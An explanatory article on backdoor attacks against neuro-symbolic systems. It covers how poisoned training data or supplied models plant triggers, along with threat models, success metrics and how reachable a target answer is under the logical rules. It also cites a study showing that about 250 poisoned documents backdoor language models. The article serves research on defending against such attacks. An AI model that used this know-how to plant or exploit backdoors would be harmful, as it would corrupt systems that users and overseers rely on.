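# Backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic systems through poisoned data and poisoned models

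## Neuro-symbolic systems and backdoors

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, which recognises things in raw input such as images, with explicit logical rules, which reason over what the network has recognised. For example, a system might receive a picture of a handwritten 3 together with the number 8, and have to return their product. The network classifies the picture as a 3, and a short program multiplies 3 by 8 to get 24. The 3 is the *concept*, the intermediate symbol that the network extracts from the raw input. The 8 is the *context*, clean information that goes straight to the rules. The multiplication rule is the *symbolic program*, which is the same for every input and computes the final answer from the concepts and any context.

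A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input carries a particular mark. Someone who can tamper with the training data or the training itself can plant one. Research on backdoors in ordinary image classifiers goes back to 2017. Work on neuro-symbolic systems is much newer, and Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, as the first systematic evaluation. They wanted to know whether rules that permit only certain answers also block the answer an attacker wants. One of their four tasks is the multiplication above, with one handwritten digit and one context number from 0 to 9. The task usually has two pictures, but they used one to avoid having to choose which should carry the mark.

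### From concepts to answers

A network is seldom certain of what it has classified. For each picture it gives ten probabilities, one per digit, which add up to one. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a programming language of that name which carries these probabilities through the rules. It extends ProbLog, an older logic language in which a programmer attaches a fixed probability to a fact; in DeepProbLog a neural network can supply the probability instead. For a system with one picture and one context, Corallo and colleagues write the result as

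P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[K(z, c) ⊨ y]

Here x is the picture, c the context, y a possible answer, and z runs over all the concepts. The network assigns probability p(z | x) to concept z. K is the symbolic program, and the bracket equals 1 if the program derives y from z and c, and 0 otherwise. The probability of an answer is therefore the total probability of all the concepts that lead to it.

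Take a network that gives the picture a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 4, with 8 as the context. Only the digit 3 leads to 24, so

P(24) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

and only the digit 4 leads to 32, so

P(32) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The system returns 24, and every other answer has probability zero. An answer such as 25 would have probability zero for any picture, since no digit times 8 makes 25. If the context is 0 instead, both digits lead to the answer 0. The two terms then add up to 1, so the system gives this answer probability 1 however uncertain the network is about the picture.

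With two pictures, the sum has more terms. *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI* (Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues, 2022) works through the probability that two handwritten digits add up to 1. The software first finds the relevant rules and facts and rewrites them as a logical formula: either the first digit is 0 and the second is 1, or the first is 1 and the second is 0. It then compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, in which each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition. In the paper's example, the circuit gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

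The circuit also makes training possible. A training example for the multiplication task consists of the picture, the context 8 and the answer 24, with no label identifying the digit in the picture as a 3. Because the circuit contains only additions and multiplications, the software can calculate how a small change in each digit's probability would change the probability of the right answer, and it uses the result to adjust the network's weights. In this example, the only way to make 24 more probable is to make 3 more probable. The network learns nothing from an example with context 0, because the answer 0 has probability 1 whatever the picture shows. Over many examples, the network learns to distinguish the digits using only the final answers.

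The approach works well where data are scarce. In the 2022 chapter, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network on adding two digits. After 30,000 training examples, DeepProbLog scored 97.2% and the plain network 93.5%. After 3,000 the scores were 92.2% and 78.3%, and after 300 they were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results with 300 examples varied by about 25 points. When they replaced 60% of the training labels with random numbers, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% on clean test data, while the plain network reached 52.7%.

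Results like these help explain why people expect rules to make a system robust, but they provide little evidence about attackers. Random wrong labels push the network in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker's labels all push it in the same direction and accompany a mark that it can learn to detect. Corallo and colleagues make the same distinction between natural noise and deliberate manipulation, and give it as a reason for testing backdoors separately.

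### Rules that compute the answer, and rules that only shape training

In DeepProbLog, the symbolic program computes every answer, during training and afterwards. An answer the program cannot derive gets probability zero, whatever the network outputs.

Other systems use the rules only in the objective that training minimizes. Semantic loss, for example, adds a penalty when the network's outputs break a logical constraint. Manhaeve and colleagues call such constraints soft because the trained network should obey them more often than one trained without them, but is not guaranteed to do so.

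Logic Tensor Networks also belong here. They give each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training raises these values. Guranda (2025) attacked them in a bachelor thesis at TU Delft, *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*.

### Backdoors, triggers and target labels

The term *backdoor* comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that, for example, lets in anyone who types the attacker's secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) apply the idea to learned models in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their example is a face recognition system at a company's doors that identifies staff correctly but mistakes anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for an employee with access to most rooms. The glasses are the *trigger*, the change to an input that activates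 the backdoor. The employee with this access is the *target label*, the answer the attacker wants for inputs that carry the trigger.

In symbols, let f be the model, x a clean input with correct answer y, and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants both

f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = y_t

where y_t is the target label. The first condition matters as much as the second, because a model that does badly on ordinary inputs will not get past whoever checks it.

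Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give an intuition for how one network can classify clean inputs correctly and still respond to a trigger. They picture two networks side by side, an honest classifier and a trigger detector, with a last step that switches to the attacker's answer whenever the detector fires. The attacker usually can't add a second network, since the customer has specified the architecture, so the detector has to fit into the classifier's weights, which it did in their experiments. A backdoored digit classifier had filters in its first layer that specialised in detecting the trigger, and a backdoored traffic-sign detector had groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

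The traffic-sign experiments also illustrate the two conditions. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored detectors, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. On clean signs, a detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the backdoored ones averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%. When a stop sign carried the trigger, the backdoored detectors classified it as a speed-limit sign in 90% to 94% of cases. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

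A plain network can learn to map a trigger directly to an answer. In a system like DeepProbLog, the trigger is in the image, which affects only the term p(z | x) of the formula. The trigger doesn't change the context c or the program K. With context 8, it can change the answer from 24 to 32 only by making the network read the 3 as a 4. No digit produces 25 with that context. How often some single concept produces a given target, called the target's *reachability*, therefore matters a great deal.

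### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to alter some of the training examples and let training run as usual. The share of altered examples is the *poisoning ratio*. Corallo and colleagues set it at 10% in their main experiments. They replace the original examples with altered ones, whereas Gu and colleagues keep the originals and add altered copies, so adding one copy for every ten originals gives a poisoning ratio of one in eleven. Ten per cent is a lot of data for an outsider to insert, but some attacks need far less. In the face recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, around 50 altered examples in a training set of about 600,000 gave the attack a success rate above 90%, even though the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. The tasks and triggers differ too much for a direct comparison, but effective ratios can differ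 by orders of magnitude.

*Dirty-label* poisoning changes both the input and its label. In the multiplication task, the attacker could take a picture of a 3, put a white square in its corner, leave the context at 8 and change the answer from 24 to 0. The training data have labels for the final answer but not for the concept, so the attacker can't label the marked picture as a 0 directly. But under the rules, when the context is 8, only the digit 0 leads to the answer 0, so training pushes the network towards reading the marked picture as a 0. A person looking through the data would see a clear 3, an 8 and the answer 0, and might well notice the error.

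In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and marks only pictures whose correct label is already the target, so anyone checking the labels finds them correct. The network learns a weaker link between the mark and the target, because it can classify every marked example correctly by recognising the digit alone. Some clean-label methods therefore also alter the picture in ways that people hardly notice. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe several that move an image's internal representation in the network towards that of a different image while keeping its pixels close to the original.

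### Five triggers

Corallo and colleagues and the TU Delft students took their triggers from earlier work on image classifiers.

- A BadNets trigger is a small fixed patch at a set place in the image, for instance a white square in the bottom-right corner.
- A blended trigger is a second pattern mixed semi-transparently into the image.
- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly along a smooth distortion field, the same one every time, so that it moves existing pixels and adds no new content.
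- FTrojan, by Wang and colleagues, changes selected middle and high frequencies of the image, which spreads a very faint disturbance over all of it.
- ReFool, by Liu and colleagues, lays a natural-looking reflection over the image, as if someone had taken the photograph through a window.

In their original papers, WaNet and ReFool are full attacks, of which the trigger is only one part, and neuro-symbolic studies do not always adopt the other parts. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. They found that with ordinary poisoning the network tended to learn pixel-level traces of the warp, which made the backdoor easier to detect. They therefore added training images that were warped at random but correctly labelled, to tie the backdoor to one exact warp. ReFool began as a clean-label attack, but Corallo and colleagues change the labels to match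 the other three attacks in their comparison, which leaves out blending. Their attacker supplies data but does not control the training. Their results for WaNet and ReFool therefore apply to those triggers under these conditions.

### Measuring an attack

*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It shows whether the attack has damaged ordinary performance, and most buyers of a model can measure nothing else, but it often doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues made 90 backdoored versions of a digit classifier, one for each pair of a true digit and a different target digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell.

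*Attack success rate* measures the other condition. In a *targeted* attack every triggered input should receive one chosen answer, an arrangement that the literature also calls all-to-one. Corallo and colleagues compute its success rate as

ASR = (inputs answered correctly without the trigger, whose correct answer is not the target, and which receive the target once the trigger is added) ÷ (inputs answered correctly without the trigger, whose correct answer is not the target)

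Suppose that the target is 0 and that the model correctly answers 980 of the 1,000 clean inputs in a test set. If the true answer is 0 for 180 of those 980, then 800 remain in the denominator. If the trigger changes the model's answer to 0 on 600 of the 800, the attack success rate is 75%. The restrictions exclude inputs that the model gets wrong even without the trigger and inputs whose true answer is already 0.

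An *untargeted* attack succeeds whenever the trigger turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Its success rate is the fraction of correctly answered inputs that the model gets wrong once the trigger is added. Training still requires a specific wrong label for each altered example, and Corallo and colleagues use the next answer in the list (an all-to-all shift). They then count any wrong answer as a success, even if it is not the one the shift called for. Gu and colleagues trained the same kind of attack on digits, turning each digit i into i + 1, but counted only the shifted digit as a success. Their attack still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. An untargeted success rate from one paper can therefore rest on an easier test than an all-to-all rate from another. Goldblum and colleagues use "untargeted" differently, to mean poisoning that harms a model's behaviour overall, without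 a trigger.

An attack on a neuro-symbolic system can succeed on the concept and fail on the answer, so a study must also choose where to measure success. Guranda trains Logic Tensor Networks to add handwritten digits and counts an attack as successful when the network classifies a triggered image as a 1, regardless of the sum, but she measures clean accuracy on the sum. Corallo and colleagues measure both attack success and clean accuracy on the final answer. Their success rates are not directly comparable with those in Guranda's thesis, because hers show only that the trigger changed how the network classified the digit, while theirs show that the system gave the attacker's answer after applying the rules.

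### Attacks that are not backdoors

Backdoors differ from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The attacker leaves the model's training alone and searches for a weakness it already has. The two kinds of attack can look alike. Gu and colleagues point to earlier work in which stickers on a stop sign fooled an untampered network, but there the attacker had to compute a sticker pattern that worked. With a backdoor, the attacker first picks a pattern, which can be as ordinary as a yellow Post-it, and then makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if networks stop being vulnerable to adversarial examples, because networks are meant to react to particular features of their input.

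Poisoning does not always create a backdoor. Much of the older work on poisoning aimed only to make a model perform worse. For instance, attackers sent spam filters junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate email, so the filters began to block real messages. Goldblum and colleagues classify such attacks as training-only because the attacker needs no access to the inputs that the finished model will receive. Some target a single known input, such as one person's pronunciation of one digit, but they need no trigger. Broader attacks tend to be easier to detect. In one study of collaborative training that Gu and colleagues discuss, poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time without a trigger. Testing the model on clean examples of that class would have revealed the problem.

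## Three threat models: poisoned data, outsourced training, supplied model

A *threat model* states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Backdoor attackers mostly want the same thing, so their threat models differ mainly in what they can change, which depends on how much of building the model the victim leaves to others. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks and defences for ordinary neural networks, distinguishes three scenarios.

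- **Poisoned data.** The victim trains on a dataset that comes from the attacker. The attacker can alter the dataset and nothing else. The victim chooses the network, runs the training and can clean the data beforehand.
- **Outsourced training.** The victim has clean data and a chosen network, and pays a third party, such as a cloud platform, to do the training. The attacker runs the platform and can alter both the data and the training schedule, but has to return a network with the structure the victim ordered, because the victim would notice a different one. The victim can then modify the trained network, for example by training it a little further on a small clean dataset.
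- **Supplied model.** The victim adopts a model that the attacker has already trained, either as a file or through an online interface. The attacker chose the data, the training and the structure. The victim controls what happens around the model, such as how images are cleaned up before they reach it, and can modify the model itself only with access to the file.

The attacker can do more in each successive scenario, and the victim has fewer defences. Someone who supplies a finished model can use any attack open to a data provider, because they could have trained the model on a poisoned dataset. A victim who does the training can use any defence that repairs a finished model and can also clean the training data, which is impossible for a victim who never sees that data.

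*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes only two cases. An attacker with *full control* trains the network, which covers both outsourced training and supplied models. With *partial control*, someone else trains it, and the attacker interferes with data collection and sometimes with the labels. Guo and colleagues are more precise than the survey about labels. An attacker who puts altered pictures on the internet for someone to collect can only do clean-label poisoning, because the collector will also label them. Guo and colleagues also separate knowledge from control. An attacker with partial control may still know the network's architecture and the training objective, so a study that assumes the attacker doesn't know them is adding a restriction beyond partial control.

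The threefold division is more useful for neuro-symbolic systems because a victim who outsources training has usually written the rules, whereas one who adopts a complete system may have received them from the attacker. Neither division covers everything. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six points of attack, including collaborative learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data, and poisoned code in the software used to build models. Poisoned code is a real possibility in neuro-symbolic systems, since few people write their own software for combining rules with networks. In a bachelor thesis at TU Delft, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Becerra Merodio (2025) used a public third-party library for the logical penalty in training and warned that errors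 in the library could have affected the results.

### Who can alter what

Li and colleagues list what the attacker controls in an ordinary network: the training set, the training schedule, the model and the processing around it. In a neuro-symbolic system, an attacker might also reach the concept labels, the context and the symbolic program. The table covers all of these parts under each of the three scenarios.

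| Part of the system | Poisoned data | Outsourced training | Supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labels for the final answer | Yes, unless the victim does the labelling | Yes | Yes |
| Labels for the concepts | Only if the dataset includes them | Yes, and the attacker can add them | Yes, and the attacker can add them |
| Context in the training examples | Yes, if it comes with the dataset | Yes | Yes |
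| Context when the system is in use | No | No | No |
| Training code and objective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Only through the data | Yes, within the structure the victim ordered | Yes, and the structure as well |
| Symbolic program | No | During training only, if the victim runs its own copy afterwards | Only if it comes with the model |

Many neuro-symbolic datasets, like the one for the multiplication task, have no concept labels. Concept labels give the attacker more to change, but they also give the victim a way to check the data. If the attacker changes only the answer, so that the record contains the concept 3, the context 8 and the answer 0, the victim can find the contradiction by running the rules over the record, without looking at the picture. If the attacker also changes the concept label to 0, the record obeys the rules, and only a person who compares it with the picture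 will find the error. Corallo and colleagues leave this stronger attacker, who poisons both kinds of label, to future work, but suggest that the attacker might get past the rules with concepts that are wrong but logically consistent.

In some systems the concept labels are also the final labels. Becerra Merodio's network assigns 40 attributes to photographs of faces, and the rules relate these attributes to each other, for instance that anyone with a moustache is male. An attacker who can change the labels of such a dataset can therefore change the concept labels too.

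The context is part of each training example, so a data provider could in principle alter it. Corallo and colleagues rule this out because in practice the context may be fixed in advance, and because changing it together with the image would make the attacker's problem much simpler, reducing the attack to an ordinary backdoor in the network. In all three scenarios, the victim sets the context when the system is in use.

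Control of the symbolic program matters most in systems like DeepProbLog. A dishonest training platform can change the program freely during training, but if the victim connects the returned network to a clean copy of the rules, the system still cannot output answers that those rules exclude. The same is true when the victim uses a supplied network with their own rules.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a victim downloads an image encoder, the large part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numerical features, and adds a small layer that maps those features to concepts. The victim writes the rules and trains the new layer on clean data. If the encoder is poisoned, the attacker has supplied only the lower part of the model. The attacker can make a triggered picture of a 3 produce features typical of a 0, but has to guess which concepts the victim's layer will assign to them. The backdoor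 also has to survive any further training of the encoder. Guo and colleagues list survival under fine-tuning (further training on new data) and pruning (removing parts of the network to save computation) among the requirements for such an attack. If the victim leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and trains only the new layer, this requirement mostly no longer applies. In either case, the victim still controls the program and the context.

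An annotator who can change labels but not images is harder to classify. Ordinary dirty-label poisoning requires changing both. Guo and colleagues treat labelling as an optional extra for someone who already interferes with data collection, so their definition of partial control does not quite fit. The annotator can still plant a backdoor by using what Li and colleagues describe as a *semantic* trigger, which is a natural part of the input. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through it. If the annotator changed the label to 0 for every barred 7 and left plain 7s alone, training would push the network towards reading a barred 7 as a 0. The annotator can only use the barred 7s already in the dataset. This is a form of the poisoned-data scenario with a weaker attacker than the one Corallo and colleagues tested, who can also alter the images.

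If an attacker supplies a complete system, including its rule file, they also control which answers are possible. A single extra rule could make 3 and 8 give 25 without any backdoor in the network. The categories of Li and colleagues leave it unclear whether the rule file belongs to the model, which the supplier controls, or to the processing around it, which the victim controls. In practice, this depends on whose copy of the file the victim runs. A victim who replaces it with rules written in-house faces the same threat as someone who adopted only the network. Rules are also much easier to read than weights, so an attacker who adds a false rule to a short program risks detection.

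Some delivered systems contain no rule file. If the rules served only as a penalty during training, as in Becerra Merodio's experiments, the buyer receives a plain network and has to trust the supplier's statement that the rules were used.

### Stealth depends on who is looking

Researchers use "stealth" for several different properties. Li and colleagues consider an attack stealthier if it alters fewer training examples and changes each picture less. Guo and colleagues use "stealthiness at test time" to mean that the backdoored model is as accurate on clean inputs as a clean model, and they separately require that poisoned examples be hard to tell from clean ones. Becerra Merodio uses the word for how visible the trigger is. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another, since a white square in the corner of a picture is easy to see but may have no effect on clean accuracy. It is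 clearer to ask which observer the attack has to deceive.

Human inspection of the data is an obstacle mainly for an attacker who supplies a dataset. With outsourced training or a supplied model, the poisoned examples can stay on the attacker's computers, so a conspicuous trigger doesn't increase the risk of detection during training. It may still attract attention later, when a person or a filter checks incoming pictures. An invisible trigger doesn't always get poisoned data past inspection. Li and colleagues point out that examples with dirty labels still look mislabelled, so comparing the pictures with their labels can expose them.

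The victim can test clean accuracy in every scenario, provided they have some test data the attacker has not touched. Inspecting the weights requires the model file. Guo and colleagues call defences with this access white-box, and defences that see only inputs and outputs black-box. A victim who uses a model through an online interface is limited to black-box defences.

People can inspect the concepts a neuro-symbolic system uses, which they can't do with a plain network. When the system receives a picture of a 3 carrying the trigger, along with the context 8, and returns 0, its intermediate record shows that the network read the picture as a 0. A reviewer needs both the picture and the record to see that the network is at fault, because the record alone shows a correct calculation, 0 times 8 equals 0. The concepts may all be right on clean inputs, so reading them helps only if some of the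 inputs under review carry the trigger.

### Efficiency as cost

Becerra Merodio also uses "efficiency" for the attack success rate, the percentage of poisoned examples on which the attack works. The term is more useful as a measure of the resources an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, mainly altered examples, computation and access.

Guo and colleagues define the share of altered examples in two ways, relative to the whole dataset and relative to one class. The two can differ a lot. If a dataset has ten classes of equal size and a clean-label attacker marks 5% of all examples, all in the target class, half of that class carries the mark. Someone browsing that class would be much more likely to notice the marks than if only 5% of it were marked.

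The computation needed to make a trigger ranges from almost none, for pasting a square onto a picture, to a substantial amount. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and colleagues that uses a stand-in model to calculate a perturbation too faint to see, which then serves as the trigger. The attack succeeded around 90% of the time on traffic signs with between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training data poisoned. It avoids a visible patch, but the attacker needs a suitable model and images from the right class.

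Access is the hardest attack requirement to quantify. A malicious platform that trains the victim's model can set the poisoning ratio directly, without having to slip poisoned samples into someone else's dataset. It makes little sense to call a supplier who poisons 10% of its own data less efficient than an outsider who poisons 1% of someone else's.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, ran one attack under two threat models that give the attacker different access. The targets were plain neural networks that classify sequences such as heartbeat recordings. A second network, the generator, produces a different faint trigger for each sequence. In the supplied-model version, the attacker controls training and can alternate between training the generator and training the classifier, so that the triggers adapt to the classifier and the classifier learns to respond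 to them. The attacker then releases the classifier. In the poisoned-data version, the attacker uses the finished generator to poison 10% of a dataset, and the victim trains a new classifier on it in the ordinary way.

Jiang and colleagues ran 39 experiments, testing three kinds of network on 13 datasets. The supplied classifier gave the attacker's answer on 100% of triggered inputs in 19 experiments and on an average of 98.2% in the other 20. With poisoned data, the average was 81.6%. The supplied classifier was also harder to detect by testing its accuracy on clean inputs. For sequences with a single variable, that accuracy fell by an average of 2.45 percentage points, compared with 5.09 points for the poisoned-data version. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the classifier the victim trains on poisoned data does worse because the attacker doesn't control the training and the dataset lacks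 the clean originals of the poisoned examples. The gap may well differ in size for images or for systems with rules, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because both attacks use the same data and the same method of making triggers.

### Different threat models, the same experiment

Neuro-symbolic studies do not yet offer such a comparison. Corallo and colleagues assume a malicious data provider who can change some of the images and their final labels but does not control the training or know the network's architecture or weights. They consider this realistic where a company outsources the collection, annotation or curation of its data. Becerra Merodio chooses the supplied model from Li and colleagues' three scenarios, with an attacker who has "full control over the training stage". Although these threat models are at opposite ends of the scale of attacker control, in both studies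 the researchers mark 10% of the training examples, change the labels to suit the attack and then train the system normally.

Researchers on ordinary neural networks also use the same poisoning attack for different threat models. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how backdoors survive attempts to remove them, describes both a poisoned dataset on a public repository and a dishonest training contractor. It uses dirty-label poisoning with standard training for both, and states that the attacker does not need to change the training procedure. This is legitimate when simple poisoning succeeds, because a contractor can do anything that a data provider can. If it fails, the experiment gives little information about the contractor's other options.

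The difference between threat models matters when a study finds that rules protect a system. Becerra Merodio reports that some sets of rules, used as a penalty in training, made the attack less successful. A supplier with full control would have no reason to keep that penalty, and could reduce its weight or leave it out and still deliver a network of exactly the same shape. The finding is therefore better evidence about a victim who trains on poisoned data under rules the victim chose, which is not the threat model that the thesis states. Becerra Merodio also notes that controlling both the rules and the target label made it fairly easy to choose rules that would defend against the attack.

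The attacker in the study by Corallo and colleagues has limited power but knows more than the threat model suggests. Corallo and colleagues chose the strength of the warp and the share of poisoned data by training models with several settings and comparing the results on a validation set. A real data provider who never sees the victim's model would have to do this on a stand-in model or guess. The attacker also needs to know the rules to choose a target that they often allow, as Corallo and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a version of the calculation for an attacker who does not know how often each context occurs, but this attacker still has to know the symbolic program. That is a mild assumption for arithmetic, whose rules are widely known, but a company's private rules would be harder to guess.

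### How realistic each route is

The best recent evidence on poisoned data comes from language models. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who can publish web pages could plausibly write that many, whereas poisoning a fixed percentage of the data would soon become impractical as datasets grow.

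The number itself does not carry over to neuro-symbolic systems. In the addition task of Corallo and colleagues, even the plain network gave the attacker's answer on at most about 10% of triggered inputs when they poisoned 1% of the data, against more than 99% when they poisoned 10%. The handwritten-digit collection behind this task has 60,000 training images, so 1% amounts to several hundred altered examples. The more general finding that the number needed hardly grows with dataset size might carry over. Testing it would require keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean ones, but Corallo and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio instead.

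The attacks also differ in whether the system can produce the output the attacker wants. A language model can produce gibberish after any prompt, so once it has learned the trigger, nothing in the system blocks the attacker's output. In a system like DeepProbLog, the rules may exclude the target output, in which case the attack will fail however many examples are poisoned. The study gives good reason to doubt that large datasets are safe because of their size, but it gives no estimate of how often a neuro-symbolic attack would succeed.

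Guo and colleagues point to users who outsource training because they lack the resources to do it themselves. An untrusted contractor could then plant a backdoor and keep some control over the model after delivery. This threat is less pressing for now because the neuro-symbolic experiments use small networks. Corallo and colleagues completed about 7,780 training runs in roughly 650 hours on consumer graphics cards, an average of five minutes each, and few people would hire a contractor for such short runs. Outsourcing would be more likely for a system with a large image encoder.

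Attackers have uploaded malicious models in documented cases, although these attacks did not use backdoors in the weights. The security company ReversingLabs (2025), in *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face Platform*, reported two models on Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, whose files contained hidden code. When a victim loaded the file, the code opened a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's. The file format can store executable instructions along with the weights, and the site's scanner had not flagged the files as unsafe.

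These cases show that attackers upload hostile files to places where people look for models, and that such files can get past automatic checks. They are not evidence of backdoors with a trigger and a target label, because the harm came from ordinary malicious code and did not depend on what the network had learned. A complete neuro-symbolic system can carry both dangers, since it may include program files that the victim has to run. But a scanner that searches for malicious code does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

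## Poisoned data against a logic program

People often expect a system like DeepProbLog to resist backdoors because its rules exclude any answer that is inconsistent with them, and an inconsistent answer is what the attacker wants. Corallo and colleagues write that researchers frequently treat neuro-symbolic systems as robust by design, and they test this belief in experiments where an attacker supplies poisoned data.

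In DeepProbLog, the symbolic program computes every output, so the rules exclude inconsistent answers. This protects only against attackers whose target label the rules forbid, and attackers can choose a label that the rules allow. In the multiplication task, a trigger that makes the network read a 3 as a 0 leads to the answer 0 without breaking any rule. An attacker cannot produce the answer 13, because no two digits multiply to 13.

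Some researchers write rules specifically as a defence. Corallo and colleagues cite systems that recognise traffic signs or detect events in data streams, and whose defensive rules made them more robust to altered inputs. Those results are weak evidence about rules written for other purposes, such as arithmetic. They also concern inputs that an attacker alters after training, when it is too late to plant a backdoor.

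### One poisoned example in training

During training, DeepProbLog adjusts the network according to how the probability of the labelled answer depends on each concept, so a false label on the answer affects the concepts too. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the language, explains that the software attaches a pair (p, ∇p) to each fact instead of a single probability. The second part, ∇p, is the gradient, a list of how fast p changes as each adjustable probability changes. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) sets out how to add and multiply such pairs:

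(p₁, ∇p₁) ⊕ (p₂, ∇p₂) = (p₁ + p₂, ∇p₁ + ∇p₂)

(p₁, ∇p₁) ⊗ (p₂, ∇p₂) = (p₁p₂, p₂∇p₁ + p₁∇p₂)

As the software works through the circuit, it computes probabilities with ordinary arithmetic and gradients with the sum and product rules of calculus. It finishes with both the probability of the answer and the gradient.

In the earlier example, the attacker changed the label of a marked picture of a 3 with context 8 from 24 to 0. If the network currently gives this picture a probability of 0.90 of being a 3 and 0.01 of being a 0, then P(0) = 0.01, because only the digit 0 leads to the answer 0 in this context. The gradient of P(0) is 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for the other nine. Training usually minimizes −log P, which is about 4.6 here. The slope of this loss with respect to the probability of a 0 is −1/0.01 = −100, so a small increase in that probability would reduce the loss a lot.

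The ten probabilities have to add up to one, so other digits must lose what the 0 gains. The last layer of the network produces a score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For such a layer, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of digit k is

p_k − q_k

where q_k is the fraction of the answer's probability that comes from digit k. In this example q is 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for all the others. The slope is therefore 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for the digit 0 and 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 for the digit 3. Training raises the score of the 0, lowers the score of the 3 and has little effect on the rest. This is the same adjustment that training would make if the attacker had labelled the picture itself as a 0. Clean examples continue to teach the network that an unmarked 3 is a 3, so it can fit both kinds of example only by responding to the mark.

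With some other targets, the poisoned examples train the network towards different digits. If the attacker changes the labels to 24, an example with context 3 makes the digit 8 more probable, since 8 × 3 = 24. Contexts 4, 6 and 8 do the same for the digits 6, 4 and 3, respectively. The network receives only the picture, so its prediction can't depend on the context. If the four contexts are equally common, the loss on these examples is lowest when the network gives each of the four digits a probability of one quarter.

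In the six remaining contexts no digit produces 24, and no digit produces 13 in any context. In these cases the labelled answer has probability P = 0 whatever the network outputs, so the gradient of P is also 0. Because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, the software could skip these examples or add a tiny constant ε inside the logarithm. With the constant, the gradient of the loss is −∇P/(P + ε) = 0, so the network learns nothing from these examples either way.

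If the training objective also penalised the probability of every answer other than the label, an impossible label would push the network to spread its probability over many digits whenever the mark was present. Corallo and colleagues do not explain how their software treats impossible labels. These labels evidently did not disrupt training, because systems trained with 13 as the target still answered about 99% of clean multiplication inputs correctly.

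### Deriving reachability

Suppose that an attack works perfectly, in the sense that the network reads every triggered picture as the same concept z. The system then returns the target in exactly those contexts where the program gets from z to the target. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with such a context, which is Pr_c[K(z, c) = y_t]. The best concept for the attacker is the one with the largest share, and Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target as that largest share:

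R(y_t) = max_z Pr_c [K(z, c) = y_t]

In the multiplication task, assume that all ten contexts are equally common. If the target is 0, the digit 0 gives that product in every context, so the reachability is 1. If the target is 13, no digit works, so the reachability is 0. (Some primes are reachable, such as 7, which is 1 × 7.) If the target is 24, the digits 3, 4, 6 and 8 each work in one context out of ten. The trigger can produce only one of them, so the reachability is 0.1.

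The same calculation applies to every possible target. Of the whole numbers from 0 to 81, 45 have reachability 0 because they are not products of two digits, 36 have reachability 0.1, and only 0 has reachability 1. An attacker who is free to choose the target will choose 0, so the low average reachability overstates how much the rules protect. In the addition task, every sum from 0 to 18 has reachability 0.1, since a given digit leads to a given sum in at most one context.

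The rules are only partly responsible for these low values. Take the sum 9. Whatever the context, some digit completes it to 9, so the rules never exclude this answer. Its reachability is 0.1 only because the network doesn't see the context and can't choose the digit to match. A network that received the context as well could reach the target in any context where some digit works. The ceiling would then be

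Pr_c [K(z, c) = y_t for some z]

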